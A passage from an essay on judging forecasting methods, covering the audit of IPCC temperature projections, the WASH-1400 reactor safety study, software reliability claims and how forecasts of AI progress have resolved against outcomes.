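J. Scott Armstrong, who ran the early experiments on decomposition, spent years turning forecasting research into rules. His 2001 handbook, *Principles of Forecasting*, drew on 40 experts. His list later had 140 principles, including keeping methods simple, comparing several methods, and testing a method on data not used to build it. Free software lets anyone rate a forecasting procedure against the list.

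Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Global Warming*, used a list of 140 forecasting principles to assess the temperature forecasts of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' panel of climate scientists. They read the chapter on climate models in the panel's then-latest report and judged 127 of the principles relevant. The chapter gave enough information to rate 89 of those, and they concluded that the IPCC had violated 72 of the 89, 60 of them clearly.

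Green and Armstrong considered four of the violations serious enough to make the forecasts invalid. In their view, the IPCC had not shown that anyone could forecast long-run temperature better than by assuming no change. It had also relied on complex models, judged them partly by how well they fitted past data, and reported no errors from forecasts of data the models had not seen. Green and Armstrong wrote that claims of warming "have no more credence than saying that it will get colder". They recommended a no-change forecast because they thought nobody knew enough to improve on it, not because they predicted a stable climate.

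The score of 72 out of 89 is less objective than it looks. Green and Armstrong were the only raters, they had helped to develop the software, and the rating took each of them about an hour. They invited others to repeat the audit, but nobody had done so by the time they published. By their own account, only 31 of the 140 principles had strong empirical support, and some rested on common sense or received wisdom. Several of the violated principles, such as testing whether clients understand the methods, affect a forecast's usefulness more than its accuracy. Green and Armstrong cited evidence for particular principles, but none that forecasts with more violations have larger errors.

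### How the climate projections turned out

The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2007), in *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast*, replied that IPCC projections had already done better than a no-change forecast. Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009), in *Validity of Climate Change Forecasting for Public Policy Decision Making*, then tested the IPCC's 1992 projection of 0.03°C of warming a year against a no-change forecast. They started both forecasts from each year between 1991 and 2007 and compared them with actual temperatures up to 2008. The IPCC's errors were 16% smaller than the no-change forecast's on one temperature record and 5% smaller on another.

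They considered 17 years too short for a proper test, so they also applied the rate of 0.03°C a year to the period from 1851 to 1975. Its errors over that period were more than seven times as large as those of the no-change forecast. But this didn't test the method that produced the rate, because the IPCC's rate depended on how much greenhouse gas people would emit in the coming decades. Anyone who had used the same physics in 1850, with the much lower emissions of the time, would have projected much slower warming.

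Green and colleagues also made a checkable forecast. Their no-change method implied that every remaining year of this century would be within 0.5°C of 2008. In NASA's temperature record, 2024 was about 0.7°C warmer than 2008, so the forecast failed within 16 years. The comparison is slightly unfair, since 2008 was a cool year for its decade and 2024 was unusually warm. But steady warming from the 2008 figure at 0.2°C a decade, roughly the observed rate, would still pass the limit in 2033.

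*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) was the first systematic check of old climate projections. It compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures observed after publication. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

A climate projection can miss because the physics is wrong or because the modellers misjudged future emissions. To separate the two, the researchers divided each model's projected warming by its projected increase in forcing, which is the extra heating caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. This ratio was consistent with observations for 14 of the 17 projections. The best-known example is the middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, which overestimated warming up to 2017 by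 about 54%. Its forcing grew 27% faster than actual forcing, and once the researchers allowed for that, the projection was consistent with what happened.

In Goldman's terms, the physics was conditionally reliable, and several projections went wrong because of their inputs. But a minister in 1988 had to use the projection as published, including its mistaken emissions assumptions. So 10 out of 17 is the better measure of how accurate the forecasts were for the people relying on them, while 14 out of 17 is the better measure of how good the models were.

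Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change. The average was 0.69, so the typical error was roughly 31% of a no-change forecast's error. Every projection's central score was above zero. The models in the 2007 report, which Green and Armstrong had audited, scored 0.56 for 2007 to 2017. The researchers left that result out of their main analysis because ten years was too short to conclude much.

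Later updates give similar results. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, a page that climate scientists revise every year, shows observed warming of 0.23°C a decade from 1984 to 2025, compared with 0.29°C in Hansen's middle scenario, which therefore overestimated the rate by about 26%. In *Surface Air Temperature Trends, Climate Models vs Observations, 1979-2025*, Spencer (2026) criticizes the models but reports a similar rate of observed warming, 0.205°C a decade since 1979.

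### Did the audit fail?

Green and Armstrong wrongly inferred from the violations that the IPCC's forecasts were worth no more than a forecast of cooling. But Armstrong had a better case than the outcome suggests. In 2007 nobody had systematically compared old projections with later temperatures, and he and Green asked for that kind of evidence in their audit. Schmidt, who had dismissed the critique, later helped supply that evidence. The no-change forecast had also been nearly as accurate as the IPCC's over the 17 years that Green and colleagues could test.

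Some of the early successes were partly luck, too. Several models from the 1970s ignored the delay in warming caused by the oceans absorbing heat, which made them too sensitive. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low. The two errors roughly cancelled, so the projected temperatures were about right.

Still, the checklist left out the strongest reason to expect warming. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, as laboratory measurements show, so adding more of it to the air slows the Earth's loss of heat and warms the surface. Norton thinks every induction needs this sort of fact about its subject, and an auditor who rates only the forecasting procedure can miss it.

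In *Forecasting global climate change*, Green and Armstrong (2014) restated their case with a single "Golden Rule", that forecasters should be conservative, making proper use of existing knowledge and not going beyond it. They concluded that forecasts of dangerous warming break this rule. But what counts as conservative depends on what one thinks is already known. Someone who accepts the physics of greenhouse gases would consider the no-change forecast less conservative, because it assumes that rising emissions will have almost no effect.

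Physical theory leaves much uncertainty about how much warming to expect, though that is a much narrower question than the one Green and Armstrong raised. Some of the newest climate models respond more strongly to greenhouse gases than the IPCC considers likely, and RealClimate shows averages both with and without them. According to *The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026), a new way of grading models suggests that the excluded models were the accurate ones, and that existing policies would lead to 3.25°C of warming rather than 2.6°C.

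AI forecasters have no theory equivalent to the physics behind climate models. Nobody can derive from scaling laws when a system could do every job. AI forecasters therefore have less excuse than climate modellers had for ignoring Armstrong's advice about simple methods and out-of-sample tests. However, his default of no change would be a poor choice for AI. METR's time horizon grew so quickly in 2025 and 2026 that a no-change forecast would have been far too low.

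### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

In the early 1970s, no commercial reactor had melted down, so nobody could estimate the rate of meltdowns by counting them. American officials decided to calculate it from a reactor's parts instead. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes one official, Stephen Hanauer, as persuaded but worried. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" he asked. Earlier estimates of accident probabilities had been wildly inconsistent.

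The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, was led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen and used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree works backward from a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, to the broken parts and human mistakes that could combine to cause it.

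Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails 1% of the times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or once in 10,000. But if one in ten of each pump's failures has a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a bad repair, both fail about once in 1,000, ten times as often. WASH-1400 had to account for a vast number of such combinations, and took its failure rates from reactors, from similar equipment in other industries and, where data were lacking, from engineers' judgement.

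The team estimated about one core melt in every 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. They thought the true figure was probably within a factor of five of this in either direction.

### The Lewis review

After several years of controversy, the commission asked seven specialists, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to examine the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and recommended using it more widely. They could not say whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they believed the error bounds were generally "greatly understated".

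One calculation shows why. Rasmussen's team had to estimate the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut down the reaction, would all fail. If each rod fails once in 10,000 attempts and the failures are independent, all three fail once in a trillion. If 1% of single failures affect all three rods, all three fail once in a million. The team used the geometric average of the two figures, one in a billion. An ordinary average gives about one in two million, which is 500 times higher, and the team had no good reason to prefer either. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

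They had other complaints that apply well beyond reactors:

- **Completeness.** Nobody can list every way an accident might happen. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as the study claimed.
- **Differences between plants.** The team examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty. One of the two had an automatic pump trip that cut the calculated risk from one type of accident tenfold, and many other reactors didn't have one.
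- **Checking.** Outsiders found it very hard to follow any calculation through the report, which made proper peer review difficult.

One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, went further and doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to be highly confident that the meltdown rate was far below the limit that experience alone could establish. At the time, reactors had run for a few hundred reactor-years without a meltdown, which is compatible with a rate far higher than one in 20,000.

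The commission accepted much of this. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, the commission announced that it did "not regard as reliable" the study's estimate of the overall risk. Science Applications, Inc., an industry contractor, defended the numbers. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the results were most likely 12 times too pessimistic, and at worst less than four times too optimistic, but conceded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

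### What the reactors did

Six months after the Lewis review, one of the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling because they were misled about how much water was in the reactor. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission's priorities did not reflect this. So the team had used the method to identify the right kind of accident, whatever the faults of its final estimate of the risk.

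The number itself can now be compared with a much longer record:

| Record to 2026 | Reactor-years, roughly | Expected at one in 20,000 | Accidents with a core melt |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 (Three Mile Island) |
| World | 20,000 | 1 | 3 (also Chernobyl and Fukushima) |

The calculated rate implied about an 8% chance of three or more accidents worldwide and a 22% chance of at least one in the United States. These results suggest that the rate was too low but don't prove it, and three times the expected number is within the study's factor of five. The industry's view that the risk was 12 times lower fits the record much worse. Applied to meltdowns, it implies about 0.1 accidents worldwide by now.

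Fukushima could be counted as three accidents or one. Three reactors melted down there in 2011, which brings the worldwide total to five and the rate to one in 4,000, at the edge of the study's range. But the meltdowns were not independent, because a single tsunami had knocked out the power for cooling all three reactors. Lewis and colleagues thought the study had handled shared causes like this badly.

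Defenders of such calculations reply that a world average is a poor guide to the risk at any particular plant. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design, very different from the American ones in the study, and Fukushima was unusually exposed to tsunamis. Operators also changed equipment and training after each accident, so the older record may overstate today's risk. These are good reasons not to apply the world rate to a modern plant far from the sea, but they apply equally to the original calculation, which extended the results for two reactors to 98 others. If each plant has its own accident rate, other plants' records can't confirm it, so people have to trust the calculation for that plant.

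Rasmussen's team had finished designs to study and failure data for valves, pumps and switches, advantages that AI forecasters lack. When Carlsmith estimated the risk from power-seeking AI, he had no record of past failures for any of his six premises. The most useful results of WASH-1400 came from individual branches of the trees. The biggest contributor to the risk in one type of reactor was a problem with a check valve, which operators had dealt with by the time Lewis and colleagues reported. A breakdown of AI risk could likewise show which safeguard matters most, even if nobody should rely on the final percentage.

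### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the early 1990s, computers were controlling some airliners' flight surfaces, and engineers had to decide whether any evidence could support such a claim about software. Two papers published in 1993 concluded that, in practice, none could: *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA.

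Testing is the obvious approach, and a calculation shows why it falls short. If a program fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, its chance of running for *T* hours without failing is e^(−*λT*). For 95% confidence that the rate is below *λ*, the test must be long enough that a program failing at that rate would have had only a 5% chance of getting through it:

e^(−*λT*) = 0.05, so *λT* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *T* ≈ 3/*λ*

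Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a rate of one in a billion, *T* is three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running the program on 1,000 computers at once would cut this to 340 years. The tests would also have to resemble real flights closely, and if the program failed, programmers would have to fix it and start the tests again, because the fixed program would technically be a different one. Nuclear engineers face the same problem with some newer reactors, for which designers calculate fewer than one core melt in a million reactor-years. Confirming that would take the world's 400 or so reactors about 7,000 years, even if they were all of the new design.

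Littlewood and Strigini argued that someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and sees it run for *T* hours without failing, should give it only about a 50% chance of running for another *T* hours without failing. This is Laplace's rule again, with hours in place of years. After 10,000 hours without a failure, the program is about as likely as not to fail in the next 10,000. Someone can be confident after that test that the program will run for a billion hours only if they were nearly certain of it before the test began.

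The certainty would have to come from another source, possibly good development practice. Careful specification, independent review and mathematical proof all help to remove errors, but nobody had data linking any practice to a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours. The aviation industry's standard at the time, DO-178B, required stricter practices for more critical software but stated that following them did not justify assigning a failure rate.

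Another candidate is redundancy. If three teams independently write programs that each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three should fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. That calculation assumes the failures are independent, the same mistake as with the two emergency pumps, but programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program through a million tests, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli argued that testing whether failures are independent enough to support a billion-hour claim would take as much testing as checking the claim directly.

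The best reply is that a practice can build up a record across many programs, even if no single program can. But as with the five tested fields in the example about borrowing a record, the number of separate cases matters more than the total amount of data. Suppose 1,000 programs written to the same standard each ran for three million hours without a dangerous failure. Together they would supply the three billion hours, but by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of programs written this way could still be seriously flawed. If a flawed program fails once in a million hours, a new program's expected failure rate could be as high as three in a billion hours, which is three times the limit.

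The new program must also resemble the old ones. The software that contributed to two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, broadly did what its specification required, but the specification was flawed because it let the software push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly in response to a single faulty sensor. Good programming practice can ensure that a program matches its specification, but it helps much less when the engineers have misunderstood what the program needs to do.

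The 1993 papers were about what anyone could justifiably claim beforehand, not about whether critical software is in fact safe. Airliners with computerised controls have a very good safety record. Designers can avoid needing such an extreme claim, for instance by adding a simpler backup that doesn't depend on the same software.

Most AI forecasts need less evidence than a claim of one failure in a billion hours. A forecaster who gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050 needs a method that is roughly calibrated for mid-range probabilities, which a few hundred resolved questions can test. The software argument applies to forecasts that a catastrophe is very unlikely, such as the experts' median estimate of a 0.08% chance of one by 2030 if AI progress is slow. Showing from experience alone that a risk is that low would take about 3,750 comparable periods without a catastrophe, by the rule of three.

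## How did tested methods do on AI forecasts that have since come due?

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI or extinction yet, but many shorter-term forecasts about AI have now resolved. Most of the forecasters relied on judgement rather than one stated procedure, so their scores don't measure a method directly. But some of them wrote down their reasons, and researchers have compared one large group's forecasts with those produced by simple rules, such as continuing a trend.

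Sarma and colleagues describe some of the earliest results, from forecasts of AI benchmark scores that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, superforecasters by the most. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

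### The 2022 tournament

A broader test comes from the tournament in which specialists and superforecasters spent four months discussing threats to humanity. It had 169 participants and 172 questions, 38 of which now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
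|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the superforecasters gave these results a probability of 9.7%, and the specialists gave them 24.6%. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the superforecasters were presumably more accurate than the specialists on other subjects.

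Both groups instead overestimated progress in climate technology. The specialists' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with forecasts of $3.50 and $4.50. So these forecasters didn't underestimate new technology in general, and always expecting faster progress would have made their climate forecasts worse.

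The institute also compared forecasters with two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either algorithm. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but it didn't beat the trend algorithm.

This is the closest to a direct test of trend extrapolation against human judgement in a study that includes AI. But the result covers all 38 questions, not just those about AI. The institute says the algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. AI benchmarks fit neither description, so the result doesn't show that the trend rule would have beaten human judgement on the AI questions alone.

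### A survey that was mostly right about benchmarks

The forecasters in the 2025 AI Digest survey did much better. Epoch AI reports that 421 people took part, mostly recruited through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI, though usually no more than five years. They expected fast progress, and half thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030.

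| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
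| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Some of the benchmark forecasts were easier than they look. OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 71.7%, and the organisers updated the survey's reference figures several weeks after it opened. Predicting a FrontierMath score of 40% takes less foresight when the current score is 24% than when it is 2%.

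The forecasters were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They underestimated revenue by nearly half and expected public concern to grow far more than it did. Their median forecasts gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' risk in cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. These forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to conclude much. Epoch AI suggests that the forecasters may have done worse on effects in the wider world partly because they had less high-quality data to extrapolate from.

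### Forecasts for 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a standing panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters who answer new batches of questions about AI. Most of the panel's forecasts were far below what the leaders of AI companies were predicting.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared some of these forecasts with results up to October 2026. Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, had forecast a best FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. That was faster progress than most of the panel expected, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. He had also forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

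The panel's low expectations for AI on that test extended well beyond 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only a quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on the test's hard problems by 2030.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd puts the figure at $100 billion by July. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on economic growth and employment so far.

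Todd scored many of these forecasts before their deadlines, when those that were too low had already been proven wrong but those that were too high usually hadn't. His own median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue in 2026 may prove too high. The early misses are real, but the errors may look less one-sided once all the questions have resolved.

He found that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that events they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) shows a worse record. Of the five settled predictions on its list in September, only the prediction that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The failures included claims that AI would write 90% of code, or be smarter than any human, by the end of 2025. But the site deliberately lists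 the loudest predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI progress through 2027 in enough detail for people to check it. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, did so in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario and found an overall pace of about 65% of the scenario's. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%.

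The results behind the overall figure varied widely. The scenario predicted that SWE-bench scores would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Averaging over individual predictions would raise the overall figure to 75%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories. They were grading their own work, though they chose the less flattering method.

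Ajeya Cotra, who built the Biological Anchors model, graded ten predictions she had made in January 2026. For each of five subjects, she had named one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one she put at about 20%. In August, she concluded on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected.

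If her probabilities were right, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. By 13 August, it had probably managed three of the easier ones: finishing a Pokémon game, making a simple visual novel, and solving the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. Of the harder ones, she thought AI had in spirit produced a paper fit for a top mathematics journal, though it might not yet write well enough to do the whole job. It was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests. With more than four months left, these counts suggest she was somewhat too cautious, but with only ten predictions, she may still have been well calibrated.

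### Mathematics

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. A human later solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, cited by Todd, the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year.

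Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports two later developments. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, in 88 hours. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

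Whether the earlier forecasts were wrong depends partly on what they were forecasting. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that its expert panel's median forecast for AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Problem was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many experts who gave low forecasts cited the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

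In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains how he used that rule. He understood "solved" to mean that Clay had recognised the solution. For a solution to count by the end of 2027, someone would have had to publish it by the end of 2025, so he put the chance at 2%. He put it at 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040.

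On that reading, his 2% will probably get an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0004, even though AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis by November 2026. The score will reflect his careful reading of the rules and will be weak evidence of whether he understood AI. Someone who expected a proof in 2026 and gave 90% without checking the rules would score 0.81, close to the worst possible.

The question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), on the forecasting platform Metaculus, is even stricter. It requires an AI system to solve a problem independently and the result to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median of 17 forecasts was December 2035. Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis, so that proof may not count even if a journal publishes it.

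Ambiguous wording doesn't explain every miss. A 2054 median is decades too late under any reasonable interpretation, and Todd called his own 7% "woefully off". The 5% forecast is harder to judge. It was much too low if a correct proof was enough, but too high if Clay also had to recognize the proof within the year. Alexander treats it as a failure.

### Which reasoning went wrong?

People who gave low forecasts for the Millennium Problems often started from past cases. One problem had been solved in the 25 years since the prizes began, a rate of about 4% a year. Mayland thought even this was too high, because the problems were about 100 years old on average. Seven problems over 100 years make 700 problem-years with one solution, so the chance of solving at least one of the remaining six would be roughly 6/700, or 0.9% a year. Davidson's rate for notable conjectures, 1/170 a year for each,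 gives about 3.5% a year for six of them.

All these rates describe human mathematicians. Even if they are good estimates of how often people solve such problems, they are almost no guide to AI, whose mathematical ability was improving quickly. A forecast of 5% for 2026 roughly matches the assumption that AI would solve problems no faster than people had. The reference class provided a record of similar problems, as is usually required, but it did not meet the condition that the same causes be at work.

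In LEAP's analysis of the panellists' written reasons, those with higher forecasts relied more on recent progress, such as the Olympiad gold medals and rising FrontierMath scores, and rarely mentioned how often people had solved Millennium Problems. Those with low forecasts replied that the Olympiad gives gifted school pupils an afternoon to solve problems with known techniques, whereas a Millennium Problem can take up a whole career. Todd had made a similar and reasonable distinction between finding a known answer and having an original insight, but the gap turned out to be smaller than he thought.

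Even so, trend extrapolation didn't produce a correct date for the first solution. Someone could extend the FrontierMath scores until AI solved almost every question, but would still have to guess what score meant that it could solve a Millennium Problem. Those who trusted the trend were right about the direction, but many of them also relied on Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his team was close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution about 20 months later. Following Hassabis would have worked well here, but it would have meant trusting an insider, whose claims also need to be judged against a track record.

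The 2025 survey makes it easier to compare methods, because people could extrapolate from past values of the quantities they were forecasting. Epoch AI found that people who forecast a RE-Bench score between 0.9 and 1.2 tended to rely more on past rates of improvement. The actual score was 1.13. People who forecast lower scores gave little reasoning, and those who forecast higher ones expected developers to train specially for such tasks. On Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, some forecasters hadn't used the trend and had argued only that the test was hard.

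Other forecasters looked at the trend but misread it. Todd admits to two such mistakes. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and his forecasts were often halfway between the slow trend and the fast one. For METR's time horizon in November 2026, the slow trend gave 7 hours and the fast trend gave 32 hours. The midpoint, measured in doublings, is 15 hours, and METR reported up to 27 hours.

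A forecast midway between the two trends is often the best single number for someone who thinks each is equally likely to continue. But it can poorly describe what they expect, because one trend or the other will probably continue. A forecaster could show this by giving a range that includes both, or a separate probability for each.

His other mistake was to treat percentage scores as if they rose in a straight line. Suppose AI's score on a hard test goes from 2% to 4% in a year. There are at least three ways to extend that by another three years:

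- **Add the same number of points.** Two more points a year gives 10%.
- **Keep doubling the score.** Three doublings give 32%, though doubling has to stop before 100%.
- **Multiply the odds by the same factor.** The odds are the share of questions AI gets right divided by the share it gets wrong. They roughly doubled in the first year, from 2/98 to 4/96. Three more years at that rate gives 26%, and the score can never pass 100%.

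Low scores tend to rise slowly in percentage points at first and then much faster, so people who forecast by adding points will usually guess too low on a new test. Todd says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved afterwards.

Extrapolating trends also produced forecasts that were too high on SWE-bench and too low on revenue. Some forecasters expected the SWE-bench score to keep climbing steeply until it approached a ceiling of around 90%, but progress slowed at about 80%. On revenue, many assumed two- to threefold annual growth from the survey's figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI calculated that the true starting point at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Using that figure would have removed only part of the error, because tripling it gives $19.2 billion, while revenue actually grew about 4.8 times,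 to $30.4 billion.

Extending recent trends therefore has a better record on AI benchmarks than caution based on past cases, which did worst on mathematics. This evidence is informal, since only a few dozen people in the survey explained their forecasts and Epoch AI's account of what went wrong is partly guesswork. People's stated reasons may also differ from the process that produced their numbers, and the process is what matters under process reliabilism.

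The advantage also seems limited to technical questions. Nardo reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, and found that most of its technical forecasts held up. Kokotajlo correctly forecast that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, and then agents. His forecasts about politics and culture were mostly wrong. People who expected little change in employment and economic growth by now were right.

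### Do the usual techniques break down on AI?

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because techniques that work well in every other field seem to fail on it. He says top forecasters, including AI systems that match the best humans on ordinary questions, have underestimated AI progress every year.

Those systems are useful test cases because some follow a procedure that their makers can describe. The leading system in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* comes from the company Cassi AI. It splits a question into smaller ones, searches for up-to-date information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model review their reasoning. It ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, though the difference could easily be due to chance. If a procedure like this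 succeeds on ordinary questions but consistently underestimates how fast AI will progress, its record on ordinary questions has not carried over to AI.

The first half of that claim is still in dispute. The institute last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024 and estimates statistically how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that they worked largely alone and updated little, whereas they normally discuss and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the answer, but the institute accepts that its own comparison becomes less reliable with time. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that ten professional forecasters were still narrowly ahead of the best AI systems on 99 questions in a 2026 Metaculus contest.

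Whichever side is right, AI has improved at forecasting faster than some people expected. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, mentions a podcast in which Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one to two. Cowen was much closer. Silver is known for careful forecasting, but he too underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

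Alexander reports that some experts see no anomaly at all. One argument for their view is that many of the misses have the same cause. If AI improves faster than expected in one year, it will beat forecasts on mathematics, coding and general knowledge together, and probably on revenue too. Those misses would not be independent failures.

The 2022 tournament gives an idea of how much this matters. If the superforecasters' four AI forecasts were independent, the chance of all four results would be

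0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or about 1 in 32,000. That would be overwhelming evidence against them. But if a single burst of progress would have brought about all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the figure for the least expected one. That is about 1 in 43, which is embarrassing but could be bad luck. For the specialists, the chance is about 1 in 500 if the results were independent and could be as high as 8.6% if they weren't.

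A shared cause could more easily explain forecasts that were too low in one year than in several. Superforecasters' forecasts were too low in Steinhardt's contest, the 2022 tournament and the LEAP panel. Forecasters who had seen the earlier results could have adjusted, as the machine-learning researchers in Steinhardt's contest did. But there have been only a few rounds, and they overlap in time and sometimes in participants, so they amount to perhaps three or four independent tests, far fewer than the number of questions.

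Alexander's claim is also too broad. The 2025 survey's forecasters were close on three of five benchmarks, too low on Cybench and too high on the fifth. In an older study of its own AI questions, Metaculus found that its community clearly outperformed naive baselines. Those baselines are easy to beat, even for forecasters who consistently underestimate the pace of progress, but the result doesn't look like a complete breakdown. Superforecasters were also badly wrong about carbon capture, so AI isn't the only technology they have struggled to forecast.

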